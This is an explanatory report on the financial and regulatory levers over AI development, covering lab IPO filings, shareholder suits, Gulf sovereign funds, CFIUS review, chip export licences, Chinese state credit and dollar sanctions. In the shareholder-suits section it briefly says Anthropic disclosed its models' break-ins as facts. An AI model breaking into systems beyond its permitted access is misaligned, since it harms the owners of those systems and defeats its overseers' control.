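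SpaceX's disclosures are about more familiar harms. Satter, Wang and Dastin quote its reference to "allegations that our AI products were used to create nonconsensual explicit images" and its warning that it could lose access to some markets, as it has before. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that the company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX also names AI laws in the European Union, California and New York as risks. Those laws can require safety measures, whereas the prospectus only has to mention the laws.

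In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety, because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors. If he is right, a prospectus is a poor guide to what a lab would do in an emergency.

### How investors reacted

The warnings didn't put buyers off. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of its price range. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81 billion, a third more, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Will Hobbs, investment chief at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high, but the unknowns he named were Anthropic's defences against competitors and the size of its market.

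This is only weak evidence that safety disclosures never affect funding. Anthropic has talked about these dangers for years, so investors may have learned little from the filing. A similar admission from a company that had always called its models safe could shock investors.

A lower share price would make it more expensive for a lab to raise money and pay its staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites the filing's figure of just over a billion shares due to recipients of certain stock awards. At $83 each, those shares are worth about $85 billion. If the price halved, the recipients would lose more than $42 billion, and Anthropic might have to give them more shares or cash to keep them.

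It is less clear that this would make anyone more careful. A lab's shares could fall after a dangerous incident, but they could also fall because a competitor released a better model first. Mills points out that shareholder pressure to stay ahead could conflict with Anthropic's safety commitments.

### Shareholder suits

Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure from its prospectus, and its shares fell from $83 to $50 when the failure became public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, including the underwriters' extra allotment. If they all still held their shares and blamed the whole fall on the omission, they could claim about $37 billion, or 14% of the roughly $264 billion in cash and credit that Anthropic had after its November share sales. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall, and most such suits settle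 for a small fraction of the claimed loss.

An older case at Alphabet is more typical. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network had exposed users' private data. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Shareholders sued when the bug became public, and an appeals court ruled in 2021 that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million, about 4% of the cost of one of Van Nieuwerburgh's campuses.

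Cases like that give a lab a good reason to disclose its models' break-ins as facts, as Anthropic did, but do much less to prevent them. Investors can sue only if they have lost money because of a deception, so they have no claim against a lab that openly takes a huge risk with other people's safety and profits from it.

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for managing it badly. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require investors to own a minimum stake before they can bring such a suit. The minimum can be as high as 3% of the company's shares, which is $30 billion of stock for a company worth $1 trillion.

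### Votes, founders and public-benefit duties

Investors can propose resolutions at a listed company's annual meeting. In 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple backed a request for a report on its use of AI. Such resolutions are normally advisory, so even a majority wouldn't have forced Apple to act, but boards often pay attention to a large vote.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes in a general shareholder vote, so they could defeat a proposal to pause training even if every other shareholder supported it. Nasdaq exempts companies under this kind of majority control from some of its rules on independent directors. SpaceX, which Musk controls, says in its filing that it intends to use such exemptions.

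Founder control could still help with safety. Founders with a guaranteed majority can delay a profitable model without fearing that shareholders will vote them out. Whether they would do so depends on what they want, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do too. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board is meant to check the founders, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

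Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed company's stock, or about 24,100 shares at $83 each, can sue if directors fail to do this. But courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, and members of the public can't sue at all. In practice, the duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely compels them to.

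OpenAI accepted a stricter duty when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation controls it, and Delaware's attorney general, who supervises charities there, secured a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions. An attorney general who thought the directors were breaking that commitment could sue them without showing that any investor had lost money.

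## Gulf sovereign wealth

Abu Dhabi's government owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, and it doesn't need a bank's approval to buy more. It invests in AI mainly through MGX, a firm it launched with Mubadala, one of its sovereign wealth funds, and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait also put oil and gas money into AI. The four countries' largest sovereign funds hold about $5 trillion, according to Semafor.

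### What the funds own

MGX co-led Anthropic's February round and OpenAI's March round. It also joined Anthropic's May round and a $20 billion round at xAI in January, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). An investor that co-leads a round helps set its terms but may contribute little of the money. All funds combined paid at most 7% of OpenAI's March round, so MGX paid no more than that.

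*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares by the end of their first day of trading. Anthropic received none of that gain, only what MGX had paid for new shares. In 2024, a Mubadala subsidiary bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the failed crypto exchange FTX, and the money went towards repaying FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

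MGX also invests in data centers. It and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. The Kuwait Investment Authority has a smaller role in data centers as an investor in the AI Infrastructure Partnership, which MGX founded with the asset manager BlackRock and others. The Qatar Investment Authority joined xAI's January round and Anthropic's February round.

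Saudi Arabia has concentrated more on building at home. Its Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns 51% of Humain, a company that builds data centers and develops Arabic models. The state oil company Aramco owns the other 49%.

### Announced and funded campuses

Gulf governments have announced far more computing capacity than they have paid for. The table draws on *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026) and *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (Middle East AI News).

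| Project | Announced | Funded, licensed or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's data centers | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | $2.6 billion from shareholders for future investments and $667 million in state financing |
| Humain's chips | 600,000 from Nvidia | Licence in 2025 for the equivalent of 35,000 |
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt called Stargate UAE | First chips arrived in May 2026 |

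Humain's 3 gigawatts would cost about $123 billion at the same price per gigawatt as Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus. The $3.3 billion in the table is less than 3% of that. Humain has other money, but most of the 3 gigawatts is still only planned. Some capacity is already working, including AMD systems that are serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

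Abu Dhabi's 5 gigawatts would cost about $205 billion on the same basis. American companies are partners in the project and will probably pay for some of it, so not all of that sum should count as Gulf money.

### Why financial rules barely affect them

If Abu Dhabi wants to buy $1 billion of a lab's new shares with its own money, no bank supervisor sets a capital requirement for the purchase, because Abu Dhabi has no depositors to protect. It doesn't have to borrow, so a rise in credit spreads (the extra interest lenders charge for risk) costs it nothing. It also has no public shareholders who could demand accounts, and its largest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, doesn't publish its total assets.

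State ownership can also make the price of a loan matter less. Humain's $667 million loan came from Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, so the Saudi state backs both the lender and the borrower. If the interest rate rose, most of the extra interest would go from one part of the state to another.

Gulf sovereign wealth funds do have some ties to regulated finance. MGX's first fund closed in July with $49 billion of commitments, and *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors for the first time. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) says the fund attracted interest from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf. If American pension plans and insurers supplied a fifth of the money, a rule against such investments could take almost $10 billion from a fund of the same size.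 But MGX exceeded its target by $4 billion, so it might replace a good part of the loss.

Debt is probably a more important lever. The AI Infrastructure Partnership aims to turn $30 billion of investors' money into $100 billion of projects by borrowing the rest. If lenders refused, the partnership could fund less than a third as much, unless the sovereign funds put in more.

The funds themselves also borrow. In 2024 PIF arranged a $15 billion credit line with 23 banks, and both PIF and Mubadala sell bonds to international investors. If PIF drew the full credit line, an extra percentage point of interest would cost it $150 million a year, which it could easily afford. Losing access to lenders altogether would do more harm, but mainly to PIF's building projects in Saudi Arabia.

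An investor that manages more than $100 million of American-listed shares normally has to publish those holdings every quarter, as PIF already does. Anthropic's listing therefore makes Gulf stakes in the company easier to trace but doesn't limit them.

### Oil, the war and Hormuz

A sovereign fund can run short of cash if its government needs the money. By the International Monetary Fund's 2025 estimates, Saudi Arabia needs an oil price of roughly $90 a barrel to balance its budget, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) needs about $50. When oil sells for less, a government can cut spending, borrow, or take money from its fund.

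The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, tested this. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for most Gulf oil and gas. Saudi Arabia and the UAE can send some oil through pipelines to ports outside the strait, but Kuwait and Qatar have no such route. The World Bank expected both economies to shrink by more than 5% this year, according to the Turkish site Harici.

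Suppose two states each sell 3 million barrels of oil a day at $70, earning $210 million each. Then the strait closes and the price rises to $100. One state has a pipeline that bypasses the strait, so it still exports half its oil and earns $150 million a day, 29% less than before. The other has no pipeline, so it earns nothing and loses about $19 billion in revenue over 90 days. If it had a $500 billion fund, it could cover that loss by selling less than 4% of the fund's assets, so even a severe shock need not stop it from investing.

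In March many observers expected the war to reduce Gulf investment abroad. DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported that the money might stay closer to home. A Gulf official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni of Reuters that once the war ended, governments would look at the balance sheet and work out how to cover the losses.

Gulf sovereign funds have not slowed their investing so far. The five biggest spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, a faster pace than in the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) puts the total for the first half of the year at $53.9 billion, an all-time high, with almost half going to the United States.

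Some of those deals must have been under way before the war, so the figures may show its effect late. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Global SWF that Gulf funds will invest $136 billion in 2026. To reach that, the funds would have to invest about 50% more in the second half of the year than in the first. Mubadala alone had invested $26.2 billion by October, across all industries.

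Saudi Arabia looks the most likely to cut back abroad, because it has expensive projects at home and foreign investors are bringing in less money. *Saudi's economic transformation collides with war and falling FDI* (Hancock, 2026) describes these pressures. Kuwait set a precedent for a much larger withdrawal after Iraq invaded it in 1990, when it drew heavily on its sovereign fund to pay for the war and rebuilding.

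The funds' American assets give Washington a different kind of influence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) values UAE investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That is equal to about a third of the UAE's $3.08 trillion in sovereign assets (The National, 2026), although the American figure may include private holdings. Washington could freeze such assets or block dollar payments in a serious conflict, but it seems very unlikely to do so to a military partner merely to slow an AI lab. Times Kuwait argues that few other markets could absorb so much Gulf money, which gives the funds a reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

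### American review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since a 2018 law took effect, it can also review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, important infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review such a stake only if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to private technical information, or a say in some important decisions.

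1. The investor and the company file a notice. Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a review itself.
2. CFIUS has 45 days to look for national security risks and usually another 45 to investigate further.
3. It can approve the deal, negotiate conditions or refer the deal to the president.
4. The president has 15 days to decide and can block the deal, or order a sale if it has already closed.

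These powers can be effective. In 2023 American officials reportedly forced an Aramco-backed venture fund to sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up in which Sam Altman had invested. Such a block is also hard to avoid by changing lenders, because it applies to the owner.

Much of the Gulf's AI investment would fall outside CFIUS's authority. If MGX bought 3% of Anthropic and received no special rights or information, CFIUS normally couldn't review the purchase. It also couldn't review most new data centers on empty land, because the investor isn't buying an existing business, unless the site was near a military base or another sensitive place.

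CFIUS also has to identify a security risk posed by the particular foreign investor. It could stop MGX from seeing Anthropic's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but it couldn't block MGX's investment on the grounds that Anthropic was developing AI too fast.

An investor must notify CFIUS of some deals if the American company would need an export licence to send its technology to that investor. In July 2026 the Commerce Department removed the need for certain licences for approved companies in the UAE, so those companies will have fewer mandatory filings, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026).

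### Licences for chips

Gulf governments can pay for data centers without American lenders, but they still want American chips. That gives the Commerce Department much more power over a campus in Abu Dhabi than any bank regulator has.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If a rack holds 72 of these chips, Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus has about 84,000, so each licence would equip roughly 80 megawatts, or about 8% of Stargate UAE. The licences came with security conditions, but officials gave few specifics publicly, and Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reports that people familiar with the approvals wouldn't elaborate.

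The July rule went much further for the UAE. It lets approved organisations there receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. They include UAE government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic isn't on the list. The approvals have several conditions:

- G42 and Core42 lose their automatic approval on April 6, 2027 unless they become American companies by then. After that they would have to apply for a new one.
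- Every final user of the chips in the UAE must have approval, so an approved company can't simply pass them to an unapproved tenant.
- State-owned corporations don't share the government agencies' approval. MGX therefore still needs licences, although the department says it will review its applications favourably.
- Limits on Chinese users remain. A company with headquarters in China still needs a licence even in the UAE, as does the use of the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence, according to Covington (2026).

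The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). If matching means investing an equal amount, Stargate UAE's first gigawatt would bring roughly $41 billion to American data centers. The United States can use chip licences to restrain AI development in the Gulf, but granting them on these terms helps fund AI development at home.

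A stricter administration could change the terms, and the April deadline is an early opportunity to do so. Congress is also considering several chip-control bills, and Hancock reports that their supporters gained momentum after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November. For now, Washington seems more interested in attracting Gulf money than in restricting it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticised the favourable treatment of MGX, which used a digital currency from a company with ties to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment.

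### A year of Gulf money and a year of frontier spending

The $136 billion forecast for 2026 covers everything the Gulf funds buy, including property, finance and energy. The table compares this total with earlier estimates of AI spending alone, so the figures are not comparable.

| Yearly spending | Amount | What $136 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AI buildout | $1.2–1.5 trillion | 9–11% |
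| Five hyperscalers' capital expenditure | $760 billion | 18% |
| Bank project loans and private credit for AI | $145–290 billion | 47–94% |
| Anthropic's commitments, spread over ten years | $90 billion | About 18 months |

If, more realistically, half the money went to AI, it would pay for about 5% of the buildout. If the US government then blocked all of it and developers replaced two thirds of it, total spending would fall by less than 2%.

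The Gulf funds matter more as a replacement for other investors. A rule that halved bank and private credit lending for AI would remove between $73 billion and $145 billion a year. The funds could in principle replace nearly all of that if they made no other new investments, although their governments would hardly want to put so much into one industry.

Gulf sovereign wealth funds could also sell existing assets. Selling 5% of their $5 trillion each year would raise $250 billion, enough for 17% to 21% of the buildout. But much of that wealth is in domestic companies and property that are slow to sell, and AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* describes the funds' growing role at home. In a single year, they could more easily rescue one large lab than replace the whole industry's lenders.

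## Chinese state finance and Chinese companies' own money

Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company that trains the Hy models, had ¥102 billion ($14 billion) more cash than debt in September 2025. A year later it had ¥14 billion more debt than cash. Its capital expenditure was ¥166 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to its third-quarter results. Chinese AI developers are using up their cash for the same reason as American ones, but the Chinese state owns most of the banks that could lend them more.

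### What the big companies can pay themselves

*腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* ("Tencent's quarterly capital spending rises to ¥81.4 billion") (韦, 2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow in the third quarter was −¥69.1 billion, and would have been +¥16.9 billion without advance payments for computing. The advance payments therefore came to ¥86 billion, slightly more than the quarter's capital expenditure of ¥81.4 billion. Tencent records them under operating cash flow, so its capital expenditure understates what it spends on AI. *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that managers expect advance payments to fall but spending to stay near its peak for another year.

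Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, took in ¥15.7 billion from its operations in the same quarter, Yicai reports, and had a free cash flow of −¥34.5 billion. It can afford this for some time. 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026) ("Alibaba's June-quarter results") lists ¥474.5 billion ($70 billion) of cash and investments it can easily sell. Even at the June quarter's faster outflow of ¥44.7 billion, this money would last into early 2029. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* ("Alibaba's cloud profits double"). But he expects the heaviest spending to come before then, so the money could run down sooner.

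ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao models, isn't listed and publishes no full accounts. Press reports in December 2025 put its capital expenditure at about ¥150 billion that year, with ¥160 billion planned for 2026. They put its 2025 profit at about $50 billion, roughly twice the spending planned for 2026, so ByteDance probably needs outside money least of the three.

The table scales Tencent's first nine months and Alibaba's two middle quarters up to full years. Alibaba's 2025 figure relies on the 75% capex growth that TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) reports for the June quarter.

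| Capital expenditure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | ¥140 billion | ¥240 billion |
| Tencent | ¥80 billion | ¥220 billion |
| ByteDance | ¥150 billion | ¥160 billion (plan) |
| Three Chinese companies | ¥370 billion ($51 billion) | ¥620 billion ($92 billion) |
| Five American hyperscalers | $380 billion | $760 billion |

The Chinese companies spent about an eighth as much as the American ones in both years. Tencent's advance payments for the third quarter would add as much as $13 billion to the 2026 figure, and ByteDance may have exceeded its year-old plan. The table also leaves out Huawei, Baidu and the state telephone companies. But Alibaba attributes part of its spending increase to higher prices for chip components, so its computing capacity has grown by less than its spending.

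### State funds and bank programmes

Chinese authorities have announced very large sums for technology, but the announcements cover different industries and periods, and some include the same money.

| Source | Date | Amount | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | May 2024 | ¥344 billion ($47.5 billion) | About ¥224 billion assigned to three smaller funds by January 2025 |
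| National AI fund | January 2025 | ¥60 billion ($8.2 billion) | One of those three funds |
| Bank of China's AI programme | January 2025 | At least ¥1 trillion ($137 billion) over five years | Amount paid unclear |
| Policy banks' project funding | October 2025 | ¥500 billion ($70 billion) | Paid out within the month, across many industries |
| National venture fund | December 2025 | Goal of nearly ¥1 trillion over 20 years | Three regional funds of more than ¥50 billion each |
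| Central bank's technology loan programme | Enlarged January 2026 | ¥1.2 trillion ($172 billion) | A ceiling on cheap funding for banks |

Nearly all of the national AI fund's money comes from the chip fund, so adding the two would count that money twice. Money assigned to a smaller fund has not necessarily reached a company. The policy banks (state banks that lend for government purposes) have the clearest record of payment, but they supported transport and city projects as well as AI.

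The AI fund would pay for just one of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campuses. The chip fund is almost six times larger, but it is meant mainly to help Chinese companies make semiconductors and the machines that produce them. AI labs benefit only later, when they can buy the chips.

Cities subsidise computing more directly. Shenzhen offers up to ¥500 million a year in vouchers that generally cover up to half of a company's bill for training a model, and Shanghai announced ¥600 million of computing vouchers in July 2025. Together these vouchers equal about 0.2% of the three companies' spending for 2026, so they help a start-up much more than they help Tencent. Several inland provinces have also cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centers that use Chinese chips.

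### How the state directs credit

Chinese ministries list projects they want banks to support, and banks decide whether to lend to each company. If a loan qualifies, the central bank lends the bank part of the money at a low rate, which has been 1.25% since January 2026. The finance ministry may also pay some of the borrower's interest. Under a 2024 scheme for equipment loans, it paid one percentage point, which would cut the annual interest on a ¥1 billion loan for computing equipment at 3% from ¥30 million to ¥20 million. An American regulator that made AI loans one percentage point more expensive would have the opposite effect.

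Banks still carry the risk of default and can turn borrowers down. But the state owns the largest banks and the Communist Party chooses their leaders, so senior bankers have strong career reasons to support a national priority. Banks sometimes invest as well as lend. Six state-owned banks promised ¥114 billion to the third chip fund, a third of its capital. Chinese rules normally require banks to hold a prohibitive amount of capital against a stake in an industrial company, but far less when the State Council, China's cabinet, has specially approved the investment.

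China follows the international Basel standards for bank capital, but its own regulator enforces them. If the Federal Reserve raised the capital charge on AI loans, a Chinese bank lending to Alibaba in Hangzhou wouldn't need more capital. When Chinese banks run short of capital, the state can supply it. In 2025 the finance ministry put ¥500 billion into four large banks. At the ¥10 of capital for every ¥100 of loans assumed earlier, that supports ¥5 trillion of lending, about eight times what Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance will spend this year.

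Foreign bond investors also have little influence, since they hold only about 2% of China's domestic bonds. Tencent sold five-year yuan bonds at 2.1% in September 2025. If foreign investors had demanded a much higher rate, Tencent could have borrowed in China.

Directed credit can waste a lot of money. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that as much as 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was idle. Many local governments and companies had built data centers quickly, some with chips or locations that didn't suit AI customers. A private lender might have refused to fund these projects. More directed credit like this wouldn't have given a frontier lab what it needed.

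### Where foreign money still comes in

In August 2026 Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares, all of it to pay for AI. Foreign funds can buy Hong Kong shares freely unless their own governments forbid it, so this sale is probably the largest recent link between Chinese AI and Western regulated finance. If foreigners had bought every share, they would have supplied about 11% of the three companies' 2026 capital expenditure. Blocking foreign buyers would have cut that spending by less than 4% if the companies had replaced two thirds of the money, and Alibaba could have replaced all of it from savings.

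Investors from mainland China could also buy more. In 2025 they bought a record net HK$1.4 trillion of Hong Kong shares through the trading link between the mainland and Hong Kong exchanges. The link mostly handles existing shares, so these investors couldn't simply have replaced the buyers in Alibaba's sale, but their demand supports the price of new shares.

Removing Alibaba from the New York Stock Exchange would also do limited harm, because investors can exchange each New York share for eight Hong Kong ones. Some American funds might have to sell, and if that lowered the price, Alibaba would raise less from each new share it sold. Offshore bonds are a smaller source of money. In September 2025, Alibaba raised $3.2 billion from convertible bonds, mostly for data centers. That is about 9% of its estimated capital expenditure for 2026.

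Independent labs have smaller savings and rely more on outside investors. When they listed in Hong Kong in January, Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised about $560 million and MiniMax raised about $620 million. Abu Dhabi's largest sovereign fund was among the main buyers of MiniMax's shares, so Gulf money reaches Chinese labs as well as American ones. Chinese chip designers can list in Shanghai, where mainland investors dominate. In December 2025, Moore Threads raised ¥8 billion there and MetaX raised ¥4.2 billion.

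American venture money mattered more in earlier years. A congressional committee found in 2024 that five American venture firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese technology companies, including $1.9 billion in AI companies. Foreign investors still own most of ByteDance. US rules now bar many new investments of this kind, but the companies keep the money they already raised. Moonshot, a lab with dollar investors, had already gained a large Chinese investor in 2024, when Alibaba bought about a third of it.

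Cities are a less dependable replacement. Local governments' income from selling land rights fell from ¥8.7 trillion in 2021 to ¥4.9 trillion in 2024, and the central government has had to help them refinance ¥10 trillion of hidden debt. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to put about ¥1.8 billion into Zhipu, more than a third of what it later raised by going public. A poor city may not be able to repeat such an investment. The central government could step in for a lab it considered important, but probably not for every start-up a city had supported.

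### The November rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have got around American limits on chip exports by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A firm called Speedmatrix ran such chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

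A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. The Commerce Department's export-control office issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains the main terms:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The same applies to a few other countries' companies.
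- The rule looks at where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so Alibaba can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.
- Computing is significant above 12 million units of processing performance. Data centers that work together as one system count together.
- A data center that already serves Chinese companies above that limit has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.
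- Advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

Each Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit allows roughly 760. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same processing speed as the H100. With 760 H100s, the same run would take about five months instead of two, and frontier models now use far more computing than V3 did. Renting 760 chips at each of several unconnected sites would help a lab serve customers but hardly help with one large training run.

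The rule's weak point is that a customer could hide its owner from the supplier behind other companies, as a borrower can with an SPV. But a data center that breaks the rule risks losing access to Nvidia's next chips, and it can't replace Nvidia as easily as a borrower can replace a bank.

### Is money or chips the limit?

Alibaba's situation suggests that money is not the main limit on how much computing Chinese developers buy. The company has tens of billions of dollars in savings and raised $10 billion for AI in August, yet Wu said in November that changing rules on computing might lead it to cut its long-term data-center targets and its investment plan. Wu also said the chip rules created uncertainty about supply, and set a target of 30% to 45% for next year's cloud growth, down from 53% in the latest quarter.

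Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions hold back every Chinese developer and could delay Tencent's next model, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) ("Tencent says capital spending will stay at its peak in 2027"). Lau thinks Chinese chips are already good enough for answering users' questions and that domestic supply will eventually catch up for training too. Both executives were speaking to investors, who would rather hear that a company is short of chips than cash. But both companies have been able to raise money and have kept spending through several quarters of heavy outflows.

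The clearest estimate of the delay concerns Moonshot. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. The estimate assumes a complete cut-off, which licences or smaller rentals might prevent. A longer interval also wouldn't necessarily halve Moonshot's progress, since each release could be a bigger improvement. Still, a six-month delay is far longer than the three weeks at most that a cut in American bank lending would cause under the earlier assumptions, though the comparison is rough because it sets one lab's releases against a whole industry's spending.

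Zhipu has already fallen behind. It planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but American labs have become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Zhipu did release GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models with about three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Better design can make up for some missing chips, at least for a while.

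Money matters more to labs like Zhipu than to Alibaba. Zhipu's listing raised enough to pay for only 7% of one 200-megawatt campus. With more money, it could outbid other Chinese companies for rented chips, but that would leave them with fewer and China's total supply unchanged. Chips that Chinese labs can't rent become available to others. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in a few weeks.

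Over several years, spending can increase China's supply of chips. Alibaba expects its own chip division to supply much more computing in 2027 and 2028, and the national chip fund is paying for factories that could reduce the country's chip shortage. A financial lever would slow Chinese AI most if it reached those factories, but state-owned banks and the finance ministry fund them, and no Western regulator supervises either.

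## Sanctions, dollar payments and limits on outbound investment

Chinese AI companies depend on New York banks when they pay in dollars, and the American government has authority over those banks. The government can also stop Americans from investing in the companies and punish foreigners who help them.

### A dollar payment through New York

Suppose a Chinese lab owes a Malaysian data center $5 million for a month of computing. Both companies and their banks are outside the United States. The two banks don't hold dollars with each other, so each uses a correspondent, a bank in New York that keeps an account for it and makes payments on its behalf.

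1. The lab tells its bank in Beijing to pay.
2. The Beijing bank instructs its correspondent, which takes $5 million from the Beijing bank's account.
3. The correspondent sends the money to the Malaysian bank's correspondent, often through CHIPS, a private system for large dollar payments.
4. The second correspondent adds $5 million to the Malaysian bank's account.
5. The Malaysian bank credits the data center.

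A dollar payment comes under American law as soon as it reaches a New York bank. Schenk (2026), in *The Dollar's Dominance*, traces CHIPS to 1970, when London's growing offshore dollar market was producing more payments than correspondent banks could easily handle. In 2025, CHIPS carried an average of $2.01 trillion a day among 42 participants, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). American officials can therefore watch a large share of the world's dollar payments by supervising a few dozen banks.

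New York banks use software that searches payment messages for the names of sanctioned parties and countries. If the software finds a blocked party, the New York bank must freeze the money, so the Beijing bank can't take it back and try another route.

Foreign companies can also break American law themselves. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) from the US Departments of Commerce, Treasury and Justice explains that a foreigner may not cause an American bank to violate sanctions, even if the bank doesn't know what it is handling. Toll, an Australian freight company, paid $6.1 million over 2,958 apparent violations, including payments that caused American banks to violate sanctions.

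If both companies had dollar accounts at the same foreign bank, the bank could transfer the money on its own books without sending the payment through New York. But the data center company would probably have to go through New York when it spent the dollars elsewhere.

### What each list forbids

| Measure | What Americans may not do | Can the company still pay in dollars? |
|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | Have any dealings with the company | No |
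| List of Chinese military-industrial companies | Buy or sell its listed shares and bonds | Yes |
| Outbound investment rules | Buy private stakes in some Chinese developers | Yes |
| Entity List | Send it American goods or technology without a licence | Yes |

Full blocking is the most severe of these measures, and it extends to any company that blocked parties own by half or more.

Secondary sanctions threaten foreigners whose deals don't touch the United States. The Treasury can block a foreign company for helping a sanctioned one, or close a foreign bank's accounts in New York. Suppose the Malaysian bank earns $1 million a year from the data center and $300 million from all its dollar business. If keeping this customer carried a 1% risk of losing a year's dollar business, the expected loss would be $3 million, so the bank would do better to drop the customer. This is why banks often turn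 away customers they could legally serve.

Presidents normally impose these sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The law applies only to unusual threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States, so it is poorly suited to restraining OpenAI or Anthropic, however dangerous their models might be.

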